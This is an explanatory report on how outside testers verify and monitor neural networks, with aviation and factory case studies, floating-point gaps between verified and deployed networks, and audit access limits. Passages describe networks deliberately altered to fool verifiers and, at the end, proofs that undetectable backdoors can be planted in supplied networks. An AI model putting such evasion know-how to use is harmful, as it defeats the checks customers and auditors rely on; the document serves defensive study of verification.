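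EASA concluded that formal methods can help to check stability, robustness and intended behaviour, and that the tools need further development before they can handle larger networks. These conclusions are about the methods, and a maintenance manager deciding whether to rely on the estimator would also need the number of proofs, counterexamples and timeouts for each property, which EASA's summary does not give. Collins had a commercial interest in a good result. Cofer (2023) listed "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area" among the project's goals in slides on the work.

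The only known consequence is further research, and no correction to the estimator has been reported. EASA planned to use the results in MLEAP, a project on approving machine learning. It had launched MLEAP in 2022 with Airbus Protect and two of the outside testers from the first section, LNE and Numalis. Collins later developed a way to bound a network's error on unseen inputs with a mathematical guarantee instead of a confidence level. Clavière presents this method in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*.

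### Aircraft braking distance

Before landing, a crew needs to know whether the aircraft can stop on the runway. A computer can calculate the braking distance with a detailed model, but a small network that imitates the model, called a *surrogate*, needs less computing power and time. Urban, who works at the French research institute Inria and the École Normale Supérieure, analyses such a network in *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, a talk she gave at Airbus in France. The talk was a tutorial, according to its abstract, and she calls the network a "Toy Example" in her slides, so she was not assessing an Airbus product. Her analysis is still useful because anyone can check the results using the weights, which she printed in full.

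The network has six inputs (weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and runway slope), each scaled from −1 to 1, and four hidden layers of three ReLU units each. It estimates the braking distance, compares it with the runway length, and advises the crew to land or to *go around* (break off the approach and try again).

Urban first asked whether the advice is always to land when the runway length is 2,500 (presumably in metres). Interval propagation was inconclusive because it gave a range of −3,086 to 2,500 for the spare runway. The printed weights give a maximum estimate of about 1,864 for the runway needed, which always leaves at least 636 metres. The interval method had therefore raised a false alarm on a network with only 12 hidden units.

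She then shortened the runway to 1,864 and found that altitude alone could change the advice. With the other five inputs at particular extremes, the estimate is about 1,656 at the lowest altitude and just over 1,864 at the highest, so the advice changes from "land" to "go around". The proof tool reports this as a violation, but the network is not at fault. Aircraft need more runway at high airports because the air is thinner, so a good estimator should respond to altitude. Requiring that an input never change the advice on its own makes sense when that input should be irrelevant, and only someone who knows about aircraft can identify such inputs.

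Urban also measured how much of the input space several methods could analyse. The tool divides the space by halving the ranges of the five inputs other than altitude until each piece is simple enough to analyse or reaches a minimum size. In the table, a piece is simple enough if only one kind of advice is possible or if at most six units remain undecided. Halving each range once gives 32 pieces.

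| Method of calculating bounds | Analysed, ranges halved once | Time | Analysed, ranges halved twice | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 46.9% (15 of 32 pieces) | 0.16 s | 84.4% | 64.67 s |
| Symbolic formulas | 46.9% (15) | 0.31 s | 89.9% | 40.90 s |
| DeepPoly | 68.8% (22) | 0.51 s | 100% | 2.65 s |
| DeepPoly, splitting the most influential input first | 87.5% (28) | 0.20 s | 100% | 1.63 s |
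| DeepPoly and symbolic formulas combined, same splitting | 90.6% (29) | 0.20 s | 100% | 1.62 s |

Interval bounds take the least computation, but with smaller pieces the whole analysis took about 40 times as long as with the best method, because so many pieces had to be split again. The first two methods still left part of the input space unanalysed. A customer who gets an inconclusive result from one tool should therefore ask for a second attempt with tighter bounds before concluding that the network is too hard to verify.

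Splitting the input space into smaller pieces does not always tighten the computed bounds. DeepPoly bounded one output between −1,362 and 3,886 over the whole input space, but gave a wider range of −2,159 to 4,480 over one of the pieces, even though the true range over a piece cannot be wider than over the whole space.

Loose bounds also affected the explanations. For an aircraft at the lowest altitude, fixing the altitude alone is enough to guarantee the advice to land. With interval bounds, the tool reported that altitude, speed and slope all had to stay fixed. An engineer reading this would think that the speed and slope sensors were also essential to the decision.

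Airbus researchers have studied a different property for the same task. Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta (2020), in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, define a surrogate as safe if it overestimates the reference model's distance with high probability. They achieve this by *shifting* the network, which means adding a fixed amount to every estimate. If the network is never more than 20 metres too low on the test data, adding 20 metres removes every underestimate there. A statistical inequality then gives an upper bound on how often underestimates will occur on other inputs from the same source.

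The method loses some accuracy. For example, a landing that needs 1,480 metres on a runway of 1,490 metres would now lead to an unnecessary go-around. Ducoffe (2022) describes public notebooks for the method that use data on a Cessna C172, a light aircraft, so outsiders can repeat the procedure but not the test of an Airbus network.

In later slides, Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, defines local stability for surrogates. For a reference input *X*, an engineer sets a lower limit *l*(*X*) and an upper limit *u*(*X*) for the output. The network is stable if

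*l*(*X*) ≤ *f*(*Z*) ≤ *u*(*X*)

for every input *Z* within 5% of *X*. The two limits need not be equally far from the normal output. For braking distance, an engineer could allow the estimate to rise by 100 metres but to fall by only 10, because the second error is the dangerous one.

### Confiance.ai and factory inspection

The French government funded Confiance.ai, a research programme in which companies and research institutes developed methods for trustworthy AI. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe its procedure for testing a trained model with perturbations. The customer first has to state the robustness requirement as the largest tolerable change in the model's behaviour for a perturbation of a given strength. The engineer then takes these steps:

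1. Collect the information needed for the test, such as the type of task, the type of data and the perturbation.
2. Choose a suitable tool from the programme's set.
3. Apply the perturbation to the test data, run the model and measure its performance.
4. Compare the result with the performance on unaltered data.
5. If the difference is within the limit, report that the model meets the requirement. If it is slightly over, weaken the perturbation until the model passes. If it is far over, stop and report the result.

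Suppose the sorting camera may lose at most 3 percentage points of accuracy when the lamp dims by 20%. It scores 96% under the normal lamp and 91% under the dimmed one, a loss of 5 points. The engineer tries 15%, where the camera scores 94%, and it passes. This result is useful, but the engineer still has to report that the camera failed the original requirement. "Slightly" and "far" also need numbers before the test begins, since they decide whether the engineer keeps looking for a level at which the model passes. Awadid and Robert propose avoiding this problem by testing every level down to zero, regardless of the limit. This can also reveal a model that passes at 15% but fails at 10%.

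One of the programme's tools, AIMOS, links each perturbation to a physical cause. Blur in one direction represents a vibrating camera, missing rows of pixels a failing sensor, and one type of noise electrical interference. AIMOS checks *metamorphic properties*, rules about how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. A tester can check the rule "the predicted label stays the same when the camera vibrates slightly" without knowing the correct label. This saves labelling work but, like any stability test, does not show that the predicted label is correct.

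The programme's partners tried the procedure on welding inspection, industrial visual inspection and demand forecasting. Awadid and Robert withhold the detailed results because the industrial cases are confidential, so readers can't tell how many models passed, how strong the perturbations were, or whether any company changed its model. They do report that the developers improved some of the tools, including AIMOS, after feedback from industry. This is reasonable evidence that engineers in factories can carry out the procedure, but no evidence that it improves their inspection systems.

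### Faults found and repaired

The clearest report of a network that improved after testing concerns Boeing's experimental system for steering an aircraft along the ground, which uses a network to find the runway centreline in camera images. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) describes how researchers from two Californian universities and Boeing tested the complete system in a flight simulator.

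Researchers wrote a program that generated random runway scenarios and searched for those in which a neural network system failed. They grouped the failures by type and ran tests to confirm the cause of each. They then used the results to retrain the network, which removed several types of failure and improved the system's overall performance.

The test covered steering as well as image recognition, so its failures showed practical consequences, which a changed image label alone does not. The phrase "formal analysis" in the title could mislead a buyer, because the study searched simulated scenarios and did not provide a proof. A simulator may also omit conditions that cause trouble on a real runway. Boeing staff co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent report.

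Boeing also worked with Imperial College London to verify two of its neural network systems. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues used a verifier called Venus to prove the conditions under which the systems operate safely, or to produce counterexamples where they could not guarantee safety. Such results are more useful than one overall verdict because the operator can restrict the system to the conditions proven safe.

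Longuet and Elouazzani (2025) describe a newer case in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*. They examined an algorithm that combines small neural networks with other software for a space application at Thales, where they work. They could check the local robustness of the networks with Marabou, a complete verifier for networks of this type, but not that of the whole algorithm, because its designers had not built it with formal verification in mind.

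A product may not be robust even if each of its neural networks is. Suppose two networks each give a part a defect score of 0.3, and a tester proves that neither score can rise by more than 0.1. If the software scraps any part whose scores add up to more than 0.7, it will scrap this one when both scores rise to 0.4. Longuet and Elouazzani therefore claim only that their method increases confidence in the algorithm. A customer who wants a proof of the whole product has to ask for it before the design is finished.

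### Which properties engineers could write down

The engineers wrote the most useful properties where the inputs and outputs were physical quantities.

| What the engineers knew | Property | Network |
|---|---|---|
| How the output should respond to an input | More wear does not increase the estimate | Remaining life of bearings |
| Which kind of error is dangerous | The estimate is rarely below the reference | Braking distance |
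| What the answer should be in familiar conditions | Given input ranges lead to a given output range | Remaining life of bearings |
| What disturbs the camera | Performance falls by no more than an agreed amount | Visual inspection |

Neural networks for energy systems can also be tested against physical laws. In the verification competition, researchers from Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory contributed networks that predict how to run a power grid at a given demand. The properties to be verified limit how far a prediction can violate four conditions: power must balance at each point of the grid, and lines, generators and voltages must stay within their limits. Kaulen and colleagues note that the changes in demand used in the benchmark do not exactly match physical laws. The designers also chose the size of these changes so that a simple gradient search would not find a violation.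 The benchmark therefore tests the proof tools and does not provide evidence about a grid in operation.

For these networks, the designers had to build the physical equations into the network itself because the competition's file format had no sines or cosines. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version of the format, released in 2026, handles such operations. The old version also could not express properties that apply the same network twice, such as global monotonicity, which compares the outputs for two inputs that can both vary.

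Fewer testing methods suit photographs. Awadid and Robert consider formal proof unsuitable for some models because the data have too many dimensions, the tools do not support the model, or nobody has a formal specification. Their procedure for images therefore relies on perturbations, and a factory that wants its inspection camera tested should expect mostly perturbation results.

All these assessments needed people who understood the product. Kirov and colleagues thank two specialists for advice on the estimator and for the bearing data. For Confiance.ai, systems engineers, data engineers and machine learning engineers wrote the procedure together. The Boeing study needed someone to describe realistic runway scenarios and to trace each failure to its cause. A customer should budget for its own engineers' time as well as the tester's fee.

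### What the reports leave out

These few cases are a poor guide to what a typical customer would get. Most concern aerospace, where companies have large engineering departments and a regulator interested in the methods. Developers or their research partners wrote nearly all of them, and several demonstrate a tool or procedure, which gave their authors good reason to pick a network on which it worked.

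Companies and testers also rarely publish failed engagements, since a company has little reason to announce that its product did badly, and a tester has little reason to announce that it found nothing useful. Suppose that 10 of 40 engagements help the customer, and that companies publish 5 of those 10 but only 1 of the other 30. Then 5 of the 6 published reports (83%) would describe successes, although only 25% of the engagements succeeded.

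None of these cases includes an independent before-and-after study of a testing service. Even the Boeing study doesn't show how much the search for failures contributed, because retraining on more data can improve a network no matter how the data were chosen. A fair comparison would require retraining a second copy of the network with the same amount of ordinary data and testing both copies on new scenarios.

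In a factory, such a study would also need many parts. If the sorting camera misses 1% of faulty parts before the engagement and 0.5% afterwards, the factory needs about 4,700 faulty parts from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If one part in a hundred is faulty, that means about 470,000 parts in each period. A large plant could do this during normal quality control, and a testing service with several such customers could combine their data.

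## Differences between the tested and the deployed network

Testers usually examine a file of weights on their own computers. The customer runs the network on different hardware, often after converting the file to a smaller or faster form. Other software prepares the data for the network. Each of these differences can change the output. Some changes are harmless, but in one experiment compression alone changed about one label in twelve.

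### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually do a network's arithmetic in *floating point*, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common *single-precision* format keeps 24 binary digits, so it can represent 2^24 (16,777,216) but not 2^24 + 1. *Double precision* keeps 53. The sum

2^24 + 1 − 2^24

is therefore 0 in single precision, because the computer rounds 2^24 + 1 back to 2^24 before it subtracts. In double precision, the result is 1.

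The order of operations matters too, since 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in both formats. A network may add thousands of products for a single unit, and the order depends on the processor, the software library and the *batch size*, the number of inputs that the program processes together. The order can also vary from run to run. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, repeated one operation 10,000 times with the same input on an AMD accelerator and got three different outputs.

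When the voltages in the two-input network have ordinary values, near 1, single-precision rounding changes the output by less than a millionth. It can therefore change the decision only on a part whose output is within a millionth of 0.

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, measured this drift on four Raspberry Pi boards, which are small computers with ARM processors. With the standard calculation library, a small image classifier gave identical outputs for 1,000 photographs on all four boards. Switching one board to a faster library changed all 1,000 outputs but none of the labels. On average, the first 15 of 23 stored binary digits still agreed, a difference of roughly 1 part in 30,000.

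This result comes from one small network with an accuracy of 63.4%, but it is consistent with the arithmetic. It also suggests that drift could cause trouble in a factory that checks two cameras by comparing their logged scores digit by digit, because the scores would differ for every part even though both cameras sort the parts identically.

Object detectors are more sensitive because they propose many overlapping boxes and keep those with the highest scores. If two boxes have almost the same score, a tiny difference decides which one is kept. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (Li, 2025) reports such a case and fixes it by sorting the boxes by score and then by position.

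In Li's small study, 72% of 672 comparisons between a processor, a graphics card and a compiled version agreed within a set tolerance. Making the strictest tolerance a thousand times looser raised the number of passes only from 120 to 124 out of 168, so most of the failures must have had a larger cause than the tiny numerical differences Li blames. Possible causes include the order of the boxes and an operation that the software did not support.

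### Compilers and hardware

A *compiler* rewrites a network to make it run faster on a particular chip. It may merge operations or change their order. Both the compiler and the chip maker's own versions of the basic operations may contain mistakes.

Wen and colleagues generated 100,000 artificial networks from parts of about 4,000 real ones and ran them with random inputs on hardware from five makers. Of the 87,840 networks that ran on all five, 0.2% produced noticeably different outputs on AMD hardware than on an NVIDIA accelerator. The share was 0.4% for Intel, 5.1% for Huawei and 14.1% for an Apple Mac. Compiling the networks caused further differences, in about 1.1% of cases on the Huawei and Apple hardware. These percentages count artificial networks, so they don't show how many of a customer's decisions would change, but they do show that moving to another maker's chip calls for a new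 test.

Some differences were faults. On the Mac, an operation that adds a border to data overwrote part of the data when the border was very wide. Devices also treated invalid numbers differently. Software often marks a missing or impossible result as *NaN* ("not a number"), but a common operation on the Mac turned NaN into zero without warning.

This could be serious for the machine with two voltages. Suppose both sensors fail and the software records their readings as NaN. If the device carries the NaN through to the output, the output is not above 0, so the machine rejects the part. If the device turns the readings into zeros, the machine accepts every part, as it did with the dead amplifier. A tester can check for this in minutes by unplugging the sensors.

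### Compression to smaller number formats

Companies compress networks to save memory and time. The usual method, *quantisation*, replaces floating-point numbers with 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 values. On one Raspberry Pi board, this made a widely used image classifier, ResNet50V2, five times as fast.

Suppose the two-input network receives its voltages in steps of 1/64 volt, so that 256 values cover the range from −2 to just under 2. A part with voltages (1, −0.245) originally gets an output of 0.01, and the machine accepts it. Compression rounds −0.245 to −16/64, or −0.25, which makes the output exactly 0, so the machine rejects the part. The rounding changes the voltage by 0.005, thousands of times more than single-precision rounding would.

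Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found that compression changed 2.7% of the small classifier's labels, 6.8% of ResNet50V2's and 8.0% of the labels from MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. Compression can correct mistakes as well as introduce them, so the small classifier's accuracy could have risen or fallen by at most 2.7 percentage points. The original classifier had low confidence in most of the labels that changed, 0.42 on average compared with 0.83 over all the photographs.

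Compression also made each network's outputs identical across all the boards tested, because adding integers gives the same result in any order. Some Intel-type chips, however, store intermediate sums in 16 bits, where the largest value is 32,767. They cap a larger sum, such as 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 = 36,900, at that limit, so the final result depends on which products the chip adds together first. Newer chips have an instruction that avoids the problem.

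A factory with many ARM-based cameras could therefore test one compressed network and expect the same outputs from all of them if they run the same software. But a test or proof of the original network would not cover the compressed one, so the tester should ask for the compressed file.

### Preprocessing

Before a photograph reaches the network, software crops it, resizes it and rescales the pixel values. Testing and deployment may use different programs for these steps. Li lists mismatched resizing among the possible causes of disagreement but did not measure its effect.

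The way software shrinks a photograph can determine whether a defect remains in the image. Suppose a dark scratch one pixel wide has a brightness of 0.2 on metal with a brightness of 0.8, and the software shrinks the photograph to a quarter of its width. If it averages each group of four pixels, the scratch becomes a line with a brightness of 0.65, which is much fainter but still there. If it keeps every fourth pixel and drops the rest, the scratch disappears in three positions out of four and keeps its full contrast in the other.

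No amount of testing on the stored photographs would reveal a difference in how the production line and the test program prepare images. To check for one, the tester needs to save a photograph just before it enters the network on the production line and compare it with the version that the test program makes from the same raw image.

### Whether a proof still holds

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that these differences undermine proofs as well as tests. Their argument has four steps:

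1. A sound verifier bounds the *ideal* function, which the network's formulas define with exact arithmetic.
2. The customer's device computes a different function, because it rounds its results and may add numbers in another order.
3. The device's output can lie outside the verifier's bounds.
4. A property that holds for the ideal function can therefore fail on the device.

The third step is the least obvious, since careful verifiers already allow for rounding in their own calculations. Szász and colleagues prove it using sums. An example is 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 in single precision. A verifier that adds from left to right does not round, so its lower and upper bounds are both 2, which is correct for the ideal function. A device that starts with 2^24 and then adds the ones rounds back to 2^24 each time, so it gets 0 after subtracting 2^24.

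Szász and colleagues call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds hold for the ideal function and *practically sound* if they hold for the deployed one. Running the verifier in higher precision does not make it practically sound, because its bounds still describe the ideal function. A bounding method can be practically sound if the device always adds in the same order and the verifier follows that order and the device's rounding rules. If the order is unknown or varies, practical soundness is not guaranteed, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

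The argument shows that a proof can fail on the device, but not that this usually happens. Within a radius of 0.5, the output of the two-input network never falls below 0.5, and rounding changes it by less than a millionth, so that proof holds on any device with ordinary single-precision arithmetic. Proofs are at risk if the margin is very small or the rounding errors are unusually large, and someone can deliberately cause either condition.

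To test existing tools, the researchers altered a digit classifier so that it works normally in some computing environments and mislabels almost everything in others. In two of the five altered versions, the behavior depends on the number format, and in the other three on the order of addition. Their accuracy is either 98.11% or 0.11%, depending on where they run. For one version, raising the batch size from 1 to 10 on the same graphics card switched the accuracy between these two values.

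Ten set-ups of eight well-known verifiers, including DeepPoly and a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, were then tested on the altered networks with 100 images. All ten detected the easiest order-dependent version and certified none of the images. Four detected the next one. None detected the hardest, or a version that misbehaves in a number format other than the verifier's own. The hardest version did not misbehave in any of the eight environments that the researchers tried, so the verifiers missed a failure that is possible but had not been observed. The result for number formats is more worrying for a customer, because single and double precision are both common.

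### Ordinary drift and deliberate construction

False proofs are also possible for networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested a complete verifier, MIPVerify, against five implementations of the same network's convolutional layers. They adjusted the brightness of each test image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no permitted change would alter the image's label, then searched for a permitted change that did alter it when the network was run. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The fastest and least exact implementation failed in 32 of 64 cases, and the other four failed in 50 of 256 combined.

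These rates apply to images chosen to sit at the edge of what the verifier could prove. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked how often ordinary images are affected. He tested a different kind of proof, based on Lipschitz bounds, for three image classifiers in single precision. He found false certificates, but only for radii of at most two millionths. At the radii researchers normally use, which are at least 70,000 times larger, his search found none for any ordinary test image.

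He then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a million times larger while the certificates stayed the same. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates (0.25%) were now false at the normal radius. For the other two classifiers, the shares were 2.5% and 7.9%. A better search might find more false certificates.

A search for differences can also change the inputs rather than the weights. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared medical models on a single device with the same models spread over two or four graphics cards. It searched for small changes to an image that left the single-device answer correct but made the distributed one wrong. Depending on the model and software, the search succeeded for 21% to 98% of images. In one example,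 one set-up labelled a scan of the abdomen correctly and the other called it a chest X-ray. These percentages show how easily a search can find disagreements, and do not imply that hospitals would see them nearly as often.

A factory that trained its own network has little reason to fear false proofs from single-precision rounding, and should worry more about compression and preprocessing. A company that buys a network from a supplier it does not know well has more reason to fear them. If the network were altered as crudely as the one Szász and colleagues built, the company would notice after a few photographs on the real device, because nearly all the labels would be wrong. An alteration that affected only a few inputs would be much harder to notice.

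### Closing the gap

One remedy is to include the rounding in the proof. A Lipschitz certificate normally requires the margin *m*, by which the correct label leads, to exceed *L* × *r*, where *L* is the Lipschitz constant and *r* the radius. Murray adds a term:

*m* > *L* × *r* + *d*.

Here *d* is a limit on how much rounding can change the margin at the input and anywhere within the radius. For the good part in the two-input example, *m* is 1.5 and *L* is 2. If rounding could shift the output by 0.001 at the part and by another 0.001 elsewhere, the certified radius would fall from 0.75 to 0.749.

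The table gives the share of test images that each network labels correctly and that the tool could certify. Murray can lower *d* by also running the network in double precision and measuring the actual rounding error. He modified GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics cards, to allow for most single-precision rounding.

| Images | Murray, rounding ignored | Rounding included | With measurements | GPUPoly, rounding ignored | Rounding mostly included |
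|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

The two tools measure distance differently, so only columns for the same tool can be compared fairly. Murray's method loses little except on CIFAR-10, and takes a few milliseconds per image. It also rejected every certificate that his searches had shown to be false. So far it covers only fully connected networks, and it assumes standard rounding rules, which some accelerators do not follow. In *half precision*, a 16-bit format, it certified nothing. A proof assistant checked the theory, but not the separate program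 that issues the certificates.

Customers should ask what arithmetic a verifier assumes. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN assumes exact arithmetic in the network and in its own calculations. PyRAT rounds its bounds outwards, which accounts for rounding errors in its own calculations but does not show that the deployed network stays within those bounds.

Another remedy is to remove the rounding differences. Jia and Rinard suggested restricting a network's numbers to multiples of fixed steps, so that small errors vanish when the device rounds to the nearest step. Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit. The integer networks on the ARM boards show that this can work in practice if the verifier analyses the integer version.

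The simplest remedy is to test on the target device. The tester runs the same photographs through the tested network and the installed one and counts how often their labels differ. The tester doesn't need to know the correct labels, so large samples are easier to collect. If the two networks agree on all of 3,000 independent photographs, the installed network disagrees with the tested one on at most about 1 in 1,000 photographs, at 95% confidence. Photographs with scores close to the threshold are worth testing separately, because small drift can change only their labels.

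The test set-up has to match real use in every detail. A tester who processes photographs in batches of 100 to save time may make the network add numbers in a different order than it would in a camera that handles one part at a time. The software can also ignore a setting. In one of Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's attempts, it accepted a request for the faster library without an error message but used the standard one, so they compared the standard library with itself. A tester should record which library actually ran.

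If the outputs differ, the tester can save the data from both systems at several points, such as the raw image, the prepared image, each layer's values and the final score. The first point at which the saved data differ shows where to look for the cause.

### Watching the system in use

Tests on the device apply to its condition when it was tested. Afterwards the lamp ages, the lens gathers dust and the supplier changes the paint. A customer can watch for such changes by monitoring the network's inputs, outputs and mistakes.

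Inputs are the easiest to monitor. A short program can record the average brightness, contrast and sharpness of every photograph and compare them with the range covered in testing. If the robustness claim covers a lamp up to 20% dimmer than usual, the alarm should sound at perhaps 15%, so that someone can replace the lamp before the lighting falls outside the tested range. These measurements will miss changes that nobody thought to measure, such as a new surface texture with the same average brightness.

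More general detectors of unfamiliar data compare the network's intermediate values for a new photograph with those for the training photographs, and raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose one part in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of these parts and 2% of the ordinary ones. Among 100,000 parts, it would flag 95 unfamiliar ones and 1,998 ordinary ones, so fewer than one alarm in twenty would be correct. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar parts. Reacting to a rise in the number of alarms per shift often makes more sense than reacting to each alarm.

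Outputs can reveal a change even if the inputs look normal. If the sorter usually rejects 5% of parts and handles 1,000 an hour, the number of rejects per hour should nearly always be between 29 and 71. A rise to 6% would mean about 60 rejects an hour, which is within that range. Over 20,000 parts, it would mean about 1,200 rejects instead of 1,000, which is far too many to be due to chance. The count alone isn't enough to tell whether the parts or the network got worse. The number of rejects can also stay the same while the network misses more scratches and rejects more good parts.

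Settling that requires correct labels, so somebody has to inspect a random sample of parts by hand, including accepted ones. In the earlier example, the sorter was 98.3% accurate under the normal lamp and 82% accurate under one 20% dimmer. If an inspector checks 50 parts a day, that drop raises the expected number of daily mistakes from about one to nine, and would show on the first day. A drop to 96% would only raise it to two, and the inspector would need about 330 parts, or nearly a week, for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

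Performance can drop severely when the data change, as it did for conformal prediction on the COVID-19 data. But those data were tabular and came from a turbulent period, so we can infer little from them about how fast a sorting camera gets worse. A factory can find that out only by checking its own samples by hand.

The system has to keep a log for any of this to be useful later. Each entry should contain the time, the version of the network and the software, the camera settings, the score, the decision and any correction by a worker. The log should also include the raw photographs for all alarms and for a random sample of other parts. Without that sample, the tester would see only the cases that the monitor flagged as unusual.

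### When to test again

ISO/IEC's standard on formal methods has separate clauses on robustness during deployment and during operation, including one on how robustness changes. For a contract, the customer and the tester need to turn this into a list of events. A possible list for the sorting camera is:

| Event | What may have changed | First tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Every output | All of them, including searches and proofs |
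| Newly compressed or compiled network | Labels close to the threshold | Comparison with the tested version on the device |
| New processor or software library | Rounding, invalid numbers, preprocessing | The same comparison, plus the test with unplugged sensors |
| New lamp, lens or camera | Brightness, blur, noise | The same parts photographed before and after |
| New product, paint or supplier | The domain itself | Accuracy on labelled photographs of the new parts |
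| Alarm from monitoring | Unknown | Hand check of recent parts |
| Missed defect that reached a customer | Unknown | Replay of the logged photograph, then a search for similar failures |

The list saves money because most events require repeating only part of the original engagement. Updating the software library leaves the weights unchanged, so a comparison on a few thousand stored photographs may be enough. Retraining is the most expensive event because no proof about the old weights applies to the new ones.

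Each event also needs a threshold set relative to the conditions of the original test. Suppose the contract requires a retest whenever a new lamp is more than 10% dimmer than the one it replaces. Three successive lamps that are each 8% dimmer would never trigger a retest, but together they would leave the sorter with 22% less light, more than the 20% reduction that the robustness claim covers.

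## What an outside tester cannot establish

Repeating tests after each change keeps the evidence up to date, but an outside tester still depends on the company and its suppliers. The company decides what the tester can see and often supplies the answers, and the suppliers control parts of the product.

### What queries alone can support

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that no finite number of queries can establish how a black-box system behaves on every input unless the tester makes further assumptions. The tester knows the outputs only for the inputs tried, and many different networks could give the same outputs for those inputs.

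Suppose a tester queries the two-input network at the voltages (0.75, 0.25), (0.75, 0.75), (1.25, 0.25) and (1.25, 0.75), and gets outputs of 1, 2, 1 and 2. Another network could give the same four outputs and still reject the good part at (1, 0.5). But if the tester also knows that the Lipschitz constant is 2, these four outputs prove that the machine accepts the part when each voltage drifts by up to 0.5. Every point in that range is within 0.25 of a tested point in both voltages, so the output is at least 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

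The tester needs the weights to establish this constant. Using the same grid for a photograph with 3,072 values would take 2^3072 queries, but queries can still support a statistical claim, such as one based on the 3/*n* rule.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access, arguing that it should be the minimum for any audit because it works for every kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows how the system behaves in practice. The last point is an advantage over testing a file of weights, which may behave differently once installed. But it holds only if the company gives the tester the same answers as everyone else.

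### What deeper access adds

| Access | What the tester can add | What the tester still cannot learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Error rates on samples, failures found by search | Behaviour on every untested input, the cause of a failure |
| Weights and intermediate values | Gradient searches, proofs, tests of separate components | Whether the test photographs were also in the training data |
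| Training data | Copies shared with the test data, missing conditions, wrong labels | How the trained network responds |
| Code, documents and internal test results | Shortcuts in development, known weaknesses, details of deployment | Problems that nobody recorded |

White-box access can also provide evidence that a network lacks certain information. Casper and colleagues discuss whether a language model's internal values reveal a user's political views. For the sorting camera, a tester could train a small classifier to read the batch number from the network's intermediate values. If the classifier fails, the decision probably doesn't depend on the batch number in any form, though a better classifier might succeed. Success would show that the network has the information, but not that the network uses it.

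The developer's records mainly help the tester decide what to try. If they list thousands of photographs taken in summer and none from an unheated hall in January, the tester can start with cold, damp parts. Without them, the tester might spend the whole budget repeating tests the developer had already run.

Companies have good reason to withhold such material, since a competitor could copy leaked weights. One solution is for the company to run the tester's programs on its own servers. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which the tester first develops the programs on a mock network with mock data. But some results reveal the network itself. In the two-input example, the gradients at (0, 1) and (0, −1) are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which show how each hidden unit affects the output. The company would therefore need to check what the programs return, and the contract should specify who settles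 disputes over what can be released.

Inspectors can also work at the company's premises on machines that hold the weights. Casper and colleagues cite as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. They argue that confidentiality terms and legal penalties could reduce the risk of leaks to about the same level as the risk from the developer's own employees.

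Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. A contract can also grant access in stages, starting with queries and documents and adding the weights if the first results raise a question that can't be answered without them. The two sides should agree beforehand which results trigger the next stage, or the company could refuse access when the tester most needs it.

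These arrangements address most of the secrecy objection for a company that owns its network, but they don't help if the company bought the network and has no right to show it to anyone.

### Hidden behaviour in a bought network

Even full access to the weights has limits. A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change a network's output by slightly altering the input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove two results about networks that classify:

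- *With queries only*: a supplier can give any network a backdoor such that no efficient program can find even one input on which the original and the altered network differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of today's computer security does.
- *With full access*: for two particular training methods, no efficient program can distinguish a backdoored network from an honest one, even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The proof assumes that certain well-studied mathematical problems are too hard to solve efficiently.

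The full-access result covers only networks with one hidden layer, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a related result for a restricted class of deep networks.

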